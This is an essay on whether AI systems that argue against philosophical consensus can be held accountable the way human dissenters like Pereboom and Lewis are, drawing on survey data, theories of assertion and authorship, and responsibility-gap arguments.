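# AI Dissent from Philosophical Consensus and the Accountability of Human Dissenters

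## What counts as dissent, consensus and accountability in philosophy?

Philosophers disagree about most philosophical questions, but on some a clear majority of specialists holds the same view. That view is a philosophical consensus, and arguing against it, in print or in private, is dissent. Until recently only people dissented, mostly under their own names and among colleagues who could question them and remember what they had said. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now also produce philosophical arguments, some of them against majority views. It is unsettled who, if anyone, is accountable for those arguments.

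Free will is one example. Most philosophers are compatibilists, who hold that a person can act freely, and deserve blame, even if earlier causes determine everything the person does. Derk Pereboom, a philosopher at Cornell University, has argued against them for decades using four cases. In each, a man called Plum commits a murder for selfish reasons and meets the usual compatibilist conditions for blame, since he acts on his own desires and is able to respond to reasons. In the first case, neuroscientists manipulate his brain directly. In the second, they programmed him at the start of his life. In the third, his upbringing made him selfish, and in the fourth, ordinary causes did. Many readers excuse Plum in the first case. Pereboom argues that no difference between neighbouring cases is large enough to make Plum blameworthy in one but not the other, so he is blameless in the fourth too,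 and if determinism is true, everyone is in the same position as Plum in that case.

Suppose a student asks a chatbot whether compatibilism is right and gets the same four cases and the same conclusion. The premises are as good as before, but Pereboom published his argument in books under his own name. Michael McKenna, a compatibilist, replied in 2008 that nobody should concede that Plum is innocent even in the first case. Pereboom answered him in print, and later rewrote the first case after critics objected that Plum isn't an agent at all if he is constantly manipulated. The chatbot exchange ends when the student closes the window. Nobody else knows it took place, and the student has no one to write to if a premise turns out to be false.

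### How much philosophers agree

The best figures on philosophers' views come from the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, which the philosophers David Bourget and David Chalmers ran online that October and November. They invited 7,685 people, who were either regular faculty at philosophy departments in Australia, Canada, Ireland, New Zealand, the UK and the US, or philosophers in other countries who publish in English. Of these, 1,785 (23%) completed it. Everyone received 40 main questions and at least ten from a pool of 60 others. Respondents could accept a view or only lean toward it, and the published percentages combine the two.

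| Question | Most common answer | Main rivals |
|---|---|---|
| External world | It exists and we can know about it: 79.5% | Idealism 6.6%, scepticism 5.4% |
| God | Atheism: 66.9% | Theism 18.9% |
| Free will | Compatibilism: 59.2% | Libertarianism (we are free and determinism is false) 18.8%, no free will 11.2% |
| Mind | Physicalism (the mind is physical): 51.9% | Non-physicalism 32.1% |
| Abstract objects such as numbers | Nominalism (they do not exist): 41.9% | Platonism (they do) 38.4% |

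Compatibilism is a modest consensus, and Pereboom dissents from it. Physicalism is a borderline case. There is no consensus on abstract objects, so a Platonist about numbers takes a side without dissenting.

Whether a view counts as dissent also depends on whose majority one counts. *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers* (Shi and Haupt, 2026) cites the survey's finding that 77.8% of specialists in the philosophy of religion endorse theism. An atheist therefore agrees with most of the profession but dissents from most of these specialists. The figure is hard to interpret because believers may be more likely to enter the field, in which case it reflects who becomes a specialist more than the strength of the arguments for theism.

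A majority of this sort is weaker evidence than a majority in an experimental science. The number of people who hold a view is informative if the people counted are right more often than chance and reach their views independently. The survey found 900 physicalists and 556 non-physicalists. If each of them had a 51% chance of being right and judged independently, the margin of 344 would favour physicalism by a factor of (0.51/0.49)^344, or about 950,000 to one. If each had a 49% chance instead, the same margin would favour non-physicalism by the same factor. In an experimental science, researchers can learn from failed predictions, at least over time, whether their methods are right more than half the time. Philosophers have no comparable check, and they do not judge independently, since they share teachers, reading lists and referees.

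Bourget and Chalmers declined to present the results as a guide to the truth, saying it is unclear whether philosophy converges on the truth. Comparison with their 2009 survey gives some reason for that caution. Among people who answered both times, support for most positions changed by less than two percentage points in eleven years. In a comparable set of departments, the leading view changed on two questions, whether aesthetic value is objective and whether moral judgments motivate by themselves. But part of the movement between the surveys came from younger philosophers joining the profession, not from people changing their minds.

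A dissenter in philosophy may well be right, but no experiment will reveal it if they are wrong. Other people do most of the checking by asking questions and seeing how the dissenter replies.

### A test of accountability

*Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun 2025) gives a general account of that kind of checking. An agent is accountable to a forum, meaning the people entitled to judge it, if the forum can request information about what the agent did, discuss that information with the agent, and impose a sanction. Kun's example is the Magna Carta of 1215, which set up a body of 25 barons. Any four of them could bring a complaint to the king and demand redress, backed by the threat of force. The threat is essential because, as Kun writes, "if there is no sanction, then there is no accountability." The purpose of the whole procedure is its last step, in which the agent changes its conduct.

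Kun has in mind AI systems that decide on loans or steer cars, with regulators, auditors or voters as the forum. Philosophy's forum is a looser group of referees, reviewers, rivals, conference audiences and students, and the damage from a bad argument is mostly false belief and wasted time. Kun also notes that work on accountable AI usually deals with requests and responses and often leaves out debate, which is most of what philosophy's forum does.

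With those adjustments, each part of the test depends on something about the speaker. To request useful information, critics need the speaker's track record, which means knowing who is speaking and how that speaker's earlier claims fared. Discussion requires answerability, which means the speaker can reply to challenges and is bound to withdraw a claim that fails them. A sanction only works if the speaker has a stake, which is something to lose, such as a reputation or a job.

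A dissenter can have a track record, the ability to answer critics, or something to lose without having all three. David Hume, who died in 1776, has a track record that scholars still inspect, but he cannot answer critics. A blogger who writes for years under a pseudonym can build a record and reply to every critic while risking little outside the pseudonym. A professor about to retire may have a record and be willing to reply, but have little left to lose. An AI system could in principle have one of the three and lack the others, so it helps to look for each separately.

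### Models, versions and instances

We need to say what an AI system is before asking whether it has any of these. A language model is a program that continues a text. Developers first adjust its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until it predicts the next word well across an enormous body of writing. They then train it further, on examples of good answers and ratings of answers, so that it behaves as a helpful assistant. Developers release successive versions of a model, each with its own weights, often under one brand name. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 5, for example, are both called "Claude". An instance is one running copy of a version in one conversation or task. Thousands of instances can run at once, and normally none has access to what the others are writing.

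Versions of a model with a common origin can differ in outlook. Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, gave a psychological questionnaire about the world to Meta's Llama 3.1 70B before and after its assistant training. The later version rated the world as markedly less good, less safe and less alive. Instances of a single version, which share the same weights, also differ depending on the text they start from. When the researchers opened a conversation with "You are a philosopher", the ratings on that questionnaire did not change, but the answers on a separate worldview survey moved toward a spiritualist picture of reality.

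Jones, Ladyman and Nefdt argue in *Counting (on) large language models* (2026) that much of the writing on these systems assumes some way of counting them without a framework to support it. This creates a practical problem for critics. If a chatbot denies free will on Monday and defends it on Tuesday, one critic may say that a model contradicted itself, while another may say that two instances gave different answers and neither had a view to retract. A track record has to belong to one thing, which could be the brand name, the version or the instance.

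### Who stands behind an AI's dissent

Who should be held responsible for an AI's dissent depends on how the dissent came about. Sometimes it is unprompted, as when a user asks a neutral question, such as whether compatibilism is true, and the model's answer goes against the majority view. Nobody in the conversation chose that conclusion, so the nearest responsible party is the developer, whose training made the answer likely, or a company that built a product on the model and wrote its standing instructions.

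Dissent on request is different because the user picks the side. A user who asks for the best case against compatibilism gets it, and could have got the case for compatibilism just as easily. The output is therefore poor evidence of any stance in the model, and if the user later presents the argument as true, the user is the one asserting it.

A person can also publish dissent that an AI produced. Weinberg (2026) reports in *Coordinating the Philosophy Profession's Response to the Use of AI in Research* that peer-reviewed philosophy journals have carried AI-written articles and that AI-generated submissions have flooded some journals. In these cases, somebody decided to present the argument to others. If that person answers for it, the result is a proxy assertion, in which a person or organisation asserts a claim that a machine produced.

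These situations overlap. A leading question can draw out dissent the user never explicitly asked for, and a chatbot's unprompted answer becomes published dissent once somebody posts it as an essay.

Developers have written rules that bear on unprompted dissent. Anthropic's constitution, which the company uses to shape Claude's character, lists disagreeing with experts among the ways that truth-seeking may take courage. The January 2026 edition also asks Claude to match its confidence to the evidence even where official scientific or government bodies take another position, though by default Claude should not volunteer opinions on hot-button issues. Its honesty rules cover sincere assertions but not essays that argue a side at a user's request, which is close to the distinction between unprompted and requested dissent. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec put more weight on reporting.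 By default, OpenAI's models should describe the significant views fairly, give each attention in proportion to its support, and pursue no agenda of their own. Anthropic's rules therefore give a model somewhat more licence to say that the majority is wrong. Such rules govern what a model writes, but they do not provide a person whom a critic could ask to defend or withdraw a particular answer.

### What models answer when nobody picks the side

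David Freeborn, a philosopher at Northeastern University's London campus, is one of several people who have put survey questions directly to the models. He gave a number of them the 2020 PhilPapers Survey. According to Northeastern University's *What Philosophical Views do AIs Take?*, the models often agreed with one another on questions that divide philosophers. They preferred vegetarianism or veganism to eating meat, which 48.0% of philosophers accept or lean toward. They also treated reasons as more basic than value in ethics, whereas philosophers favour value by 37.4% to 25.4%. Freeborn warns against calling these answers beliefs, since a model may be playing a role and may change its answers under pressure from the user.

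Models show the same uniformity on Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about rational choice. You can take a closed box alone or take it together with an open box holding a thousand dollars. A very reliable predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box if it foresaw that you would take only that box, and nothing if it foresaw that you would take both. Philosophers lean toward taking both boxes, by 39.0% to 31.2%. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder*, reports that seven leading models of early 2026 all favoured taking one. Seven philosophers drawn at random from those who picked a side would all be one-boxers about once in 300 draws.

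None of this is dissent in the strict sense, because philosophers have no clear majority on any of the three questions. Where there is a leading view, models may just repeat it. *How different LLMs answered PhilPapers 2020 survey*, a small LessWrong experiment from January 2025, tested five older models. One model's answers on time, the trolley problem, truth, vagueness and the possibility of zombies all matched the survey's most popular option. There is little evidence so far that chatbots depart from a real philosophical consensus without prompting, and most AI dissent probably starts with a person who wanted it.

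Models also disagree less than philosophers do when told to imitate them. Shi and Haupt had seven models answer the survey's questions in the role of each of 277 real philosophers, using profiles of their specialisms and training. The philosophers' answers to a given question varied 1.4 to 2.4 times as much as the models' imitations. Part of the gap may come from the set-up, which removed the usual randomness in the models' choice of words. Imitating a philosopher is also a different task from stating a view.

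Still, the uniformity affects how to count AI dissenters. Lopez-Sola and colleagues do not treat their eight models as independent subjects, because the models share training data and methods. If seven models all take one box, that may reflect a single pattern in their training text. The 11.2% of survey respondents who deny free will are 197 people, and a critic can ask each of them why, whereas a chatbot that gave Pereboom's argument to 197 students would still be one source.

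## What does a human philosopher stake by dissenting?

Those 197 philosophers owe a critic an answer because publishing a claim means asserting it. Anyone who asserts a claim, dissenter or not, takes on obligations that don't come with guessing or asking.

### Liability and answerability

Philosophers of language often describe asserting as committing oneself to the truth of a claim. Marsili (2024), in *The definition of assertion*, divides this into two commitments. The first is liability to blame, which Marsili calls "accountability", a narrower use of the word than Kun's. If you assert something false without a good excuse, other people are entitled to criticise you and trust you less, though no code fixes the penalties and nobody has to impose them. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce compared asserting to signing a contract because of this liability. The second is a duty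 to answer challenges, which Marsili calls "discursive responsibility". If someone asks "How do you know?" or "Is that true?", you have to give adequate reasons, refer the questioner to a person whose word you relied on, or take the claim back.

Someone who makes a full assertion must answer challenges to it and is open to blame if it is false, but either burden can exist without the other. Suppose two people are missing from an office dinner and a colleague says he bets they are in bed together. If somebody asks how he knows, he can reply that he is only guessing. But if it comes out that he had kept one of them at work and never invited the other, people may rightly blame him for suggesting something false. Now suppose a debater agrees to argue, as Jonathan Swift did in satire, that it is commendable to eat children. She has to meet objections, but nobody can fairly blame her for the falsity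 of the thesis, since everyone knows it is an exercise.

Liability gives speakers a motive to answer their critics, since a good answer protects their reputation. But it doesn't create the obligation to answer, because a speaker who cares nothing for reputation still owes a reply. In philosophy, where no experiment exposes a false claim, answerability probably contributes more to accountability than liability does.

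### What a name on a paper is for

Habgood-Coote (2024), in *What's the Point of Authors?*, treats publishing in a journal as an assertion made with the journal's authority, and identifies five purposes for the list of authors. The list gives credit for the work, creates a speaker who is responsible for the claims, and helps readers judge how far to believe them. It also gives colleagues someone to praise if the paper is good and censure if it is bad. Finally, authors can turn the recognition they get into jobs, promotions and prizes, which gives them a private reason to produce knowledge that anyone can use.

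Accountability depends most on having a target for praise and censure. These range from scholarly prizes to chiding a colleague for shoddy work, and Habgood-Coote argues that a stable practice of giving both pushes researchers to do better. If the practice works well enough, readers can trust published work by default. Naming authors can also serve repression, as when the Spanish Inquisition required books to carry their authors' names to make heretics easier to censor.

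Credit and responsibility do not always belong to the same people. Habgood-Coote imagines a large research team in which one member uses the shared data to support a controversial claim. Many of the others think the claim is false. They did much of the work and have earned some credit, but they may refuse to put their names on the paper because they don't want to stake their reputations on it. The French mathematician Gaspard de Prony employed political refugees and unemployed hairdressers to calculate mathematical tables by repeated addition and subtraction. These workers also deserve credit, but only Prony, and perhaps the mathematicians who helped him plan the calculations, could vouch for the tables, defend them and correct them.

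Habgood-Coote would split authorship into four roles: contributor, writer, spokesperson and guarantor. His paper lists him among 41 contributors and as the only writer and guarantor. A philosopher who writes alone fills all four roles and has nobody to share the blame with.

### David Lewis and the incredulous stare

David Lewis, a Princeton philosopher who died in 2001, defended modal realism, one of the least popular theses in recent philosophy. It concerns possible worlds, which philosophers use to explain what "possible" and "necessary" mean. On this approach, blue swans are possible if some possible world contains blue swans, and swans are necessarily birds if they are birds in every possible world. Most philosophers who accept such worlds think of them as abstract, something like complete stories about how things might have gone. Lewis held that they are universes as real as ours, each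 with its own space and time and cut off from all the others. In his view, some of them contain real talking donkeys, and for anything you might have done but didn't, somebody very like you in another world does it.

Most philosophers did not come to accept Lewis's view that possible worlds are concrete. According to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 4.6% of those who answered the question in 2020 accepted or leaned toward it, while 54.8% favored abstract worlds and 30.0% said that there are no possible worlds.

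According to Bricker's *David Lewis* (2014), other philosophers met the view with "incredulous stares" when Lewis first proposed it in the late 1960s and early 1970s. Lewis argued at the time from ordinary language. We all say that there are many ways things could have been, and he took these "ways" to be worlds. Robert Stalnaker objected in 1976 that the phrase, if it refers to anything, seems to refer to something abstract, such as a property the universe might have had, rather than another universe. By the early 1980s, several papers had presented arguments against Lewis's view.

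Lewis answered in 1986 with a book, *On the Plurality of Worlds*. By then he had given up the defence from ordinary language, a change that *David Lewis on Ways Things Might Be* (Fisher 2024) traces through his letters. He argued instead that possible worlds let philosophers explain possibility, and much else, with fewer basic notions. He took this usefulness as a reason to think that the worlds exist.

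The contents page of Lewis's *On the Plurality of Worlds* (1986) lists a section for each of eight objections, with titles such as "How Can We Know?" and "A Road to Scepticism?". Bricker explains four of the objections.

| Objection | Lewis's reply | What he conceded |
|---|---|---|
| If these other universes exist, they are extra parts of the actual world, not alternatives to it. | "Actual" works like "here": it picks out the speaker's own world. | If they were parts of the actual world, his theory would fail. |
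| We could know nothing about universes that have no causal contact with ours. | We know about numbers without causal contact. Only knowledge of things that could have been otherwise requires it. | He sought only a draw, in which his view is no worse off than realism about mathematics. |
| Nothing we do matters morally, since the total of good and evil across all worlds stays the same. | Someone who does evil is still the cause of it, and morality lets us care most about those near us. | His view makes trouble for a utilitarianism that counts everyone in every world. |
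| The theory is too incredible to believe. | It is worth believing unless a rival gives the same benefits at a lower price. | The clash with common sense is severe and a serious cost. |

Bricker thinks Lewis overlooked a stronger version of the first objection, in which "actual" may mark a basic kind of thing, so that any universe of the same kind as ours is automatically actual. Peter Forrest and David Armstrong raised another difficulty. They argued that Lewis's principle that anything can coexist with anything leads to contradiction, since it seems to allow a world containing copies of all the worlds, which would have to be bigger than itself. Lewis restricted the principle to arrangements that size and shape permit. *Island Universes* (2013) offers a different realism about possible worlds, in which a version of the principle needs no restriction.

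Lewis also answered critics on other subjects, sometimes quickly. According to the list *Papers by David Lewis*, the *Australasian Journal of Philosophy* published his attack on structural universals (a kind of complex property) in 1986 and his comment on the replies by Armstrong and Forrest later in the same volume.

David Lewis never claimed that his case for modal realism was decisive. In *David Lewis*, a friend's recollection, Healy (2002) reports that Lewis used to say he did not know how to refute an incredulous stare. Elsewhere, in a passage on the blog Leiter Reports (2024), Lewis holds that when a philosopher seems to prove something absurd, such as the unreality of freedom, the argument is far more likely to have gone wrong somewhere than the conclusion is to be true. Many of his colleagues applied the same test to his claim that talking donkeys exist in other possible worlds. His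 defence, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Possible Worlds* describes it, was that a theory can outweigh strong intuitions if no theory that respects them explains about as much.

Philosophers honoured Lewis even though most rejected his thesis. The 2020 survey also asked people which dead philosophers they would name to describe themselves or their work. Of those who completed it, 117 (6.6%) named Lewis, as many as named Wittgenstein, and only Aristotle, Hume and Kant were named more often. So a larger share of philosophers identify with Lewis than accept his best-known view. Healy remembers him as someone who could out-argue almost anybody and who argued to get the right answer, not to get ahead. Healy was a friend, so this is not neutral evidence, but it is consistent with the survey.

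Lewis risked years of work and his colleagues' respect for his judgement by defending modal realism, and he lost little of that respect. His case may be unusual, because he had done influential work in many other areas. An unknown philosopher with the same thesis might never have been taken seriously.

### Reputation as a filter

A simple model shows how the fear of losing her reputation can keep a philosopher from publishing. She thinks that a thesis has probability p of surviving criticism. If she publishes it and it survives, she gains G in standing. If it fails, she loses L. On average she gains pG − (1 − p)L, which is positive only if p is greater than L/(G + L). With a gain of 10 and a loss of 5, the threshold is 5/15, or 1/3, and she doesn't publish any thesis she thinks is less likely than that to survive.

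Suppose that philosophers have 300 theses, that the values of p are evenly spread from 0 to 1, and that their estimates are calibrated, so that theses given a 70% chance survive 70% of the time. The theses they publish have values of p from 1/3 to 1, with an average of 2/3, so 2/3 of them survive. If failure carries no penalty, they publish all 300 and only half survive.

| Gain (G) | Loss (L) | Publish if p is above | Published | Survive | Fail | Share surviving |
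|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 1/3 | 200 | 133 | 67 | 2/3 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 300 | 150 | 150 | 1/2 |
| 20 | 5 | 1/5 | 240 | 144 | 96 | 3/5 |

With the loss in place, readers avoid 83 failures but miss 17 theses that would have survived. In the last row, the profession doubles its reward for novelty, so more papers appear and a larger share of them fail. The threshold depends only on the ratio of loss to gain, so the profession would have to double the loss too, to 10, to restore the old threshold.

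A philosopher stakes time as well as reputation, because a paper takes months to write whether or not its thesis survives. If that work counts as a loss of 2, then even with a gain of 10 and no loss of reputation, the philosopher publishes only if 10p is greater than 2, which again gives a threshold of 1/5. The time needed to write a paper therefore discourages philosophers from defending weak theses even when failure wouldn't harm their reputation.

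The model depends on philosophers knowing roughly how good their theses are. If they are twice as confident as they should be, every share in the last column halves, to 1/3 with the loss and 1/4 without it. If their confidence is unrelated to whether their theses survive, the threat of a loss reduces the number of papers without improving them. Heterodox work may also face a larger loss. With a gain of 10 and a loss of 20, the threshold for publishing is 2/3, so philosophers don't publish a dissenting thesis with an even chance of surviving, which is one way accountability can lead to conformity.

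### How other people use the record

A philosopher applies this filter before publishing. Afterwards, other people have to decide how much to trust what she wrote, and many of them cannot assess the argument for themselves. Alvin Goldman considered their position in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001). He asked how a layperson can choose between two experts who disagree, and listed five kinds of evidence:

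- the arguments the two experts give, including how well each answers the other
- how many other experts agree with each of them
- what people who can judge expertise think of them, which includes their degrees and posts
- their interests and biases
- their track records

A student who reads Pereboom and McKenna on the four cases may not be able to tell whose premises are right. She can still notice if one of them answers every objection and the other doesn't. Goldman treats that as indirect evidence of expertise, though a quick debater can be wrong. She can find out that most philosophers side with McKenna, but Goldman warned that extra experts add nothing if they would repeat a leader's opinion whether or not it was true. She can also look up where each man teaches and ask what he would lose by changing his mind. Both have a stake in the answer because they have published on free will for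 years.

Goldman thought that track records might be the best evidence of all. A layperson who doesn't know how an astronomer predicts an eclipse can still see whether it happens. Philosophers' track records provide weaker evidence, such as whether their earlier arguments held up, and whether they repaired them after good objections or withdrew what they could not repair. Lewis's retreat from ordinary language is on his record and arguably counts in his favour. Anonymous publication would hide the author's record, interests and qualifications from the student.

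Helen Longino looked at the community instead of the individual speaker. In *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990) and *The Fate of Knowledge* (2002), she argued that criticism makes a scientific community's results more objective only under four conditions. The community needs public venues for criticism, such as journals and conferences. Its members need some shared standards, so that critics can appeal to something the other side accepts. Intellectual authority has to be equal enough that no view wins just because powerful people hold it. The community's beliefs also have to change over time in response to what critics say.

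Longino wrote about science, but the duty to take up criticism fits the Lewis case well. Colleagues who only stared at Lewis gave him no objection to answer. Stalnaker's paper and those of the early 1980s did raise objections, and Lewis took them up in his book. The duty applies to dissenters as much as to the majority. Someone who repeats an argument unchanged after critics have found a flaw in it is no longer contributing to the discussion, however often they publish.

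### Defending views one does not believe

Dissenters may not believe what they publish. Habgood-Coote includes sincerity among the norms for authors, but notes that philosophers disagree about whether publishing requires belief. Alexandra Plakias argues in *Publishing Without Belief* (2019) that it does not, because an author's state of mind makes no difference to the merit of the work. She adds that requiring belief would be unfair to junior philosophers, who have to publish before their views have settled.

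Zach Barnett reaches a similar position by starting from disagreement, which is most challenging for people in a minority. If many able colleagues reject your view, perhaps you should not be confident that it is true. In *Philosophy Without Belief* (2019), Barnett proposes that you set their disagreement aside for the moment, work out where the arguments seem to you to lead, and defend that view sincerely. Will Fleisher describes an attitude he calls endorsement, in which a researcher is committed to developing and defending a theory but need not believe it.

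A philosopher who publishes a thesis without believing it is in much the same position as Marsili's debater, who has to answer objections to a thesis she does not hold. But the debater's audience knows she may not believe it, whereas a journal's readers will take the thesis as a full assertion and expect its author to stand behind it. In practice, though, colleagues usually blame philosophers for faults they can point to, such as an invalid step, a word that changes its meaning halfway through or an obvious objection left out. They seldom blame a philosopher for a false conclusion, because they can seldom show that it is false.

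Edmund Gettier's short 1963 paper persuaded most philosophers that someone can have a justified true belief without having knowledge. In *Publishing Robots*, Eva, Hadsell and Huitt imagine that he wrote it only to get tenure and did not care whether it was right. (The real Gettier almost certainly did care.) They think a journal should still have published it, because it was excellent and because editors do not ask authors about their motives.

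The filter model gives the same result. The probability p is the chance that a thesis survives criticism, not the chance that it is true. A philosopher might give a thesis a 10% chance of being true and a 60% chance of surviving. If she gains 10 when it survives and loses 5 when it doesn't, her expected gain from publishing it is 4. Philosophers therefore have a reputational incentive to publish theses that are hard to refute, and how often those are true depends on how good critics are at finding falsehoods.

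Eva and colleagues list Işık Sarıhan, Wesley Buckwalter and Rima Basu among the philosophers who defend a belief norm. Sarıhan objects that doubts usually have reasons behind them. If a philosopher doubts her own thesis because she has noticed a weak step in the argument, and publishes without mentioning it, she is withholding something her critics need. That seems right, but it supports a duty to disclose known weaknesses more than a duty to believe. A philosopher can stake her reputation on the quality of an argument without believing its conclusion, as long as quality includes being open about the argument's weaknesses.

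When philosophers publish defences of views they do not hold, it is also harder to count the experts who do hold them, as Goldman's layperson might want to. The 49 survey respondents who favoured concrete worlds were reporting what they accept or lean toward, but 49 published defences of that view could come from people who do not hold it, or from one prolific author.

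## Can an AI system be sanctioned or build a track record?

Publishing 49 bad papers would ruin even a prolific philosopher's reputation. A chatbot could write that many in an afternoon. Whether it would face any consequences for bad papers depends partly on whether it can assert a claim at all, which philosophers of language dispute.

### Two requirements for asserting

Butlin and Viebahn (2025) argue in *AI assertion* that current AI systems cannot assert. They say that to assert, a speaker must produce outputs with a descriptive function, which roughly means that the outputs are there to tell people how things are. The agents the speaker deals with must also be able to sanction it.

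A language model trained only to predict text has no descriptive function, because its training aimed at likely continuations, whether or not they were true. If the model is given the opening of a pamphlet promoting a crank theory, the likely continuation is more false claims. Developers can then train the model further based on whether its statements are correct or supported by sources. Butlin and Viebahn allow that such a model may meet the descriptive requirement, since being true is now part of its outputs' function.

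Butlin and Viebahn require sanctions because they see asserting as a social practice governed by norms. The linguist David Schlangen made a similar point in a keynote talk, saying, "If it cannot have consequences when broken, it's not a commitment" (Schlangen 2025). The consequences he had in mind ranged from mild annoyance to loss of status or freedom. As Williams and Bayne (2024) explain in *Chatting with Bots*, Butlin and Viebahn think a speaker can be sanctioned only if listeners keep track of the speaker's credibility, the speaker is sensitive to this, and losing credibility is bad for the speaker. Users can notice how often a chatbot is wrong. Some chatbots may also be sensitive to credibility, since human ratings shaped what they write. But Butlin and Viebahn think losing credibility does a chatbot no harm.

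Butlin and Viebahn compare it to a thermometer with a button that people press when a reading is wrong. After enough presses, the thermometer cleans and recalibrates itself. People keep track of its accuracy and it responds to their complaints, yet it seems odd to say that it asserts the temperature or that the button punishes it. The thermometer has no interest in being believed. Butlin and Viebahn don't fully explain what having interests requires, but they suggest that a system would probably have to be conscious, or to care about something in itself or its surroundings. They see little reason to think that current chatbots meet either condition.

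Two of their examples, Google's LaMDA and DeepMind's Sparrow, are now several years old. Some newer systems pursue a goal through a long task, which makes it harder to rule out that they care about something. But such a goal gives a system an interest in its credibility only if being disbelieved would hinder the goal. An agent that needs a person's approval to continue might lose something when that person stops trusting it. A chatbot that has just answered a question about free will has no obvious plans that disbelief would disrupt.

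### Is retraining a penalty?

One reply is that AI systems do face consequences. Users correct them, developers train them away from bad answers, and companies withdraw them. These consequences differ in who imposes them, what prompts them, and what they affect.

| Consequence | Who imposes it | What prompts it | What it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction in conversation | The critic | The error itself | That instance, until the conversation ends |
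| A thumbs-down rating | The critic, but the developer decides how to use it | Anything the user disliked | Perhaps a later version |
| Further training | The developer | Low scores from people or automatic graders | The weights, and so later conversations |
| Withdrawal of a version | The developer | Often cost or a better successor | Every instance of that version |

A correction in conversation comes from the right person for the right reason, but it doesn't last beyond that conversation. In *Do LLMs Speak?*, Leighton imagines a user who tells a model that the capital of Australia is Canberra, not Sydney. The model agrees and apologises, because the correction is now part of the text it is continuing and its training favoured such replies. In a new conversation, it may answer "Sydney" again.

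Training has lasting effects, but critics in philosophy don't control it. A good published objection can damage Pereboom's standing without his consent. Someone who finds a false premise in a chatbot's argument can only complain to the developer, who need not act. By then the instance that gave the argument has usually ended, so any training produces a changed version that never gave it. Even if most of what the model learned survives the change, much as a person survives a reprimand, a reprimand is unpleasant for the person. A low training score is a number used to adjust the model's weights, and there is no good evidence that the adjustment is bad for the model.

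The scores also measure more than accuracy. Leighton lists helpfulness, harmlessness and following instructions among the other qualities that human raters assess. Raters can't look up whether anyone has free will, as they could the capital of Australia, so on that question they will tend to reward answers that seem persuasive or balanced. If a developer marked down every denial of compatibilism, its model would become more orthodox, but the developer would have no evidence that it had become more accurate.

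The reply is still partly right. Kun holds that accountability exists to change conduct, and training can change a model's conduct more reliably than embarrassment changes a philosopher's. If the aim is to reduce false statements about capital cities, it hardly matters whether the model minds being wrong. Training can replace sanctions where developers have a good measure of success, but they lack one for most philosophical questions.

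### Guessing without anything to lose

Training can also make a model more or less likely to guess at questions it can't answer correctly. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures this with a set of factual questions called AA-Omniscience. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of questions a model guessed at, out of those it could not answer correctly. The firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026) reports rates of 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, which was then open only to selected users, and 4% for Carbon's predecessor, Gemini 4 Argon. Its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026) reports 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

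Suppose each of these models answered 60 out of 100 questions correctly. On the other 40, GPT-6.2 Astra would give about 24 wrong answers, Opus 20, Carbon four and Argon two. The models did not all run at the same effort setting, so small differences may mean little, but the gap between Astra's 59% and Argon's 4% is large.

Developers can produce such differences by changing how they score answers in training. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses none, a model does best by always guessing. If a wrong answer loses one point, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 1/2. If it loses four points, the chance must be above 4/5. The fear of losing a reputation keeps philosophers from publishing weak theses in the same way.

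The philosopher, however, holds back to protect something she could lose. A model that declines to answer has acquired a habit, and it is no worse off if it guesses wrongly tomorrow. The developer could reverse that habit in the next version by changing the scoring. A low guessing rate is well worth having because it makes a model's answers more trustworthy, much as good workmanship makes a thermometer more trustworthy.

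### Löhr's responsibility gap

If a chatbot has nothing to lose, perhaps a person or company behind it does. The philosopher Philip Nickel compared artificial speech to a father sending his eight-year-old daughter to buy flour. She does the talking, but the request is his. On this "proxy" view, a chatbot speaks for a person or a company. Guido Löhr, a philosopher at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, thinks this view works for some of what chatbots do but fails for most of it.

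In *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, Löhr starts from the idea of a responsibility gap, in which people look for someone to hold responsible and no one fits. Andreas Matthias, who introduced the idea in 2004, gives the example of an office lift that learns from the traffic in its building and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. Blaming the manufacturer seems unfair because it could neither predict nor control what the lift had learned.

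Critics answer that such cases are accidents, but Löhr thinks this answer fails for speech. If you tell me that the bank is open on Sundays, you owe it to me in particular to be right and to have a reason for saying it. He argues that we can hardly describe a conversation without referring to such obligations, so we can't treat a false statement in one as a mere accident.

His main example is Alexa 2.0, an imaginary household assistant that keeps learning from its owner after the sale. According to its manual, it needs about a year to adapt. If the owner orders chocolate through it and gets socks, the owner has a complaint against Amazon, because Alexa was only a go-between. But suppose Alexa tells the owner that the sun is shining when it isn't, or agrees to turn on the oven at six but doesn't. Amazon never claimed that the sun was shining. Its technicians may find that the device works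 as advertised and is still learning, and they can't give the owner Alexa's reason for what it said, because they have no access to one. The owner is entitled to an explanation, but nobody can give one.

Löhr concludes from this that we must either broaden our concept of responsibility to cover chatbots themselves or deny that chatbots say anything. He prefers the first option, and thinks the second would leave us with no language for what chatbots do.

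Much of the example depends on Alexa learning after it is sold. An ordinary chatbot's weights normally stay fixed between releases, whatever its users tell it, so its developer has more control than Amazon has over Alexa 2.0. But the lack of reasons is just as serious with a chatbot. Suppose one tells a student that McKenna concedes Plum's innocence in the first of Pereboom's cases, which is the opposite of what McKenna wrote. The developer can apologise for an unreliable product, but nobody at the company ever held that view about McKenna, so nobody there can explain why they held it. This matters in philosophy because giving reasons is more important there than blame.

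Butlin and Viebahn see another problem with the proxy view, which Williams and Bayne develop. Someone who reads out a script is only a channel for whoever wrote it. A spokesperson with more freedom makes her own assertions about what her employer thinks, and people can blame her if she gets it wrong. A chatbot that composes a new argument against compatibilism has no script, and if it counts as a spokesperson, it too must be open to sanction. The proxy view fits a police department that endorses every traffic fine its AI system issues, and it would fit a person who adopted a particular AI argument as her own. But developers don't usually endorse everything their chatbots write about free will.

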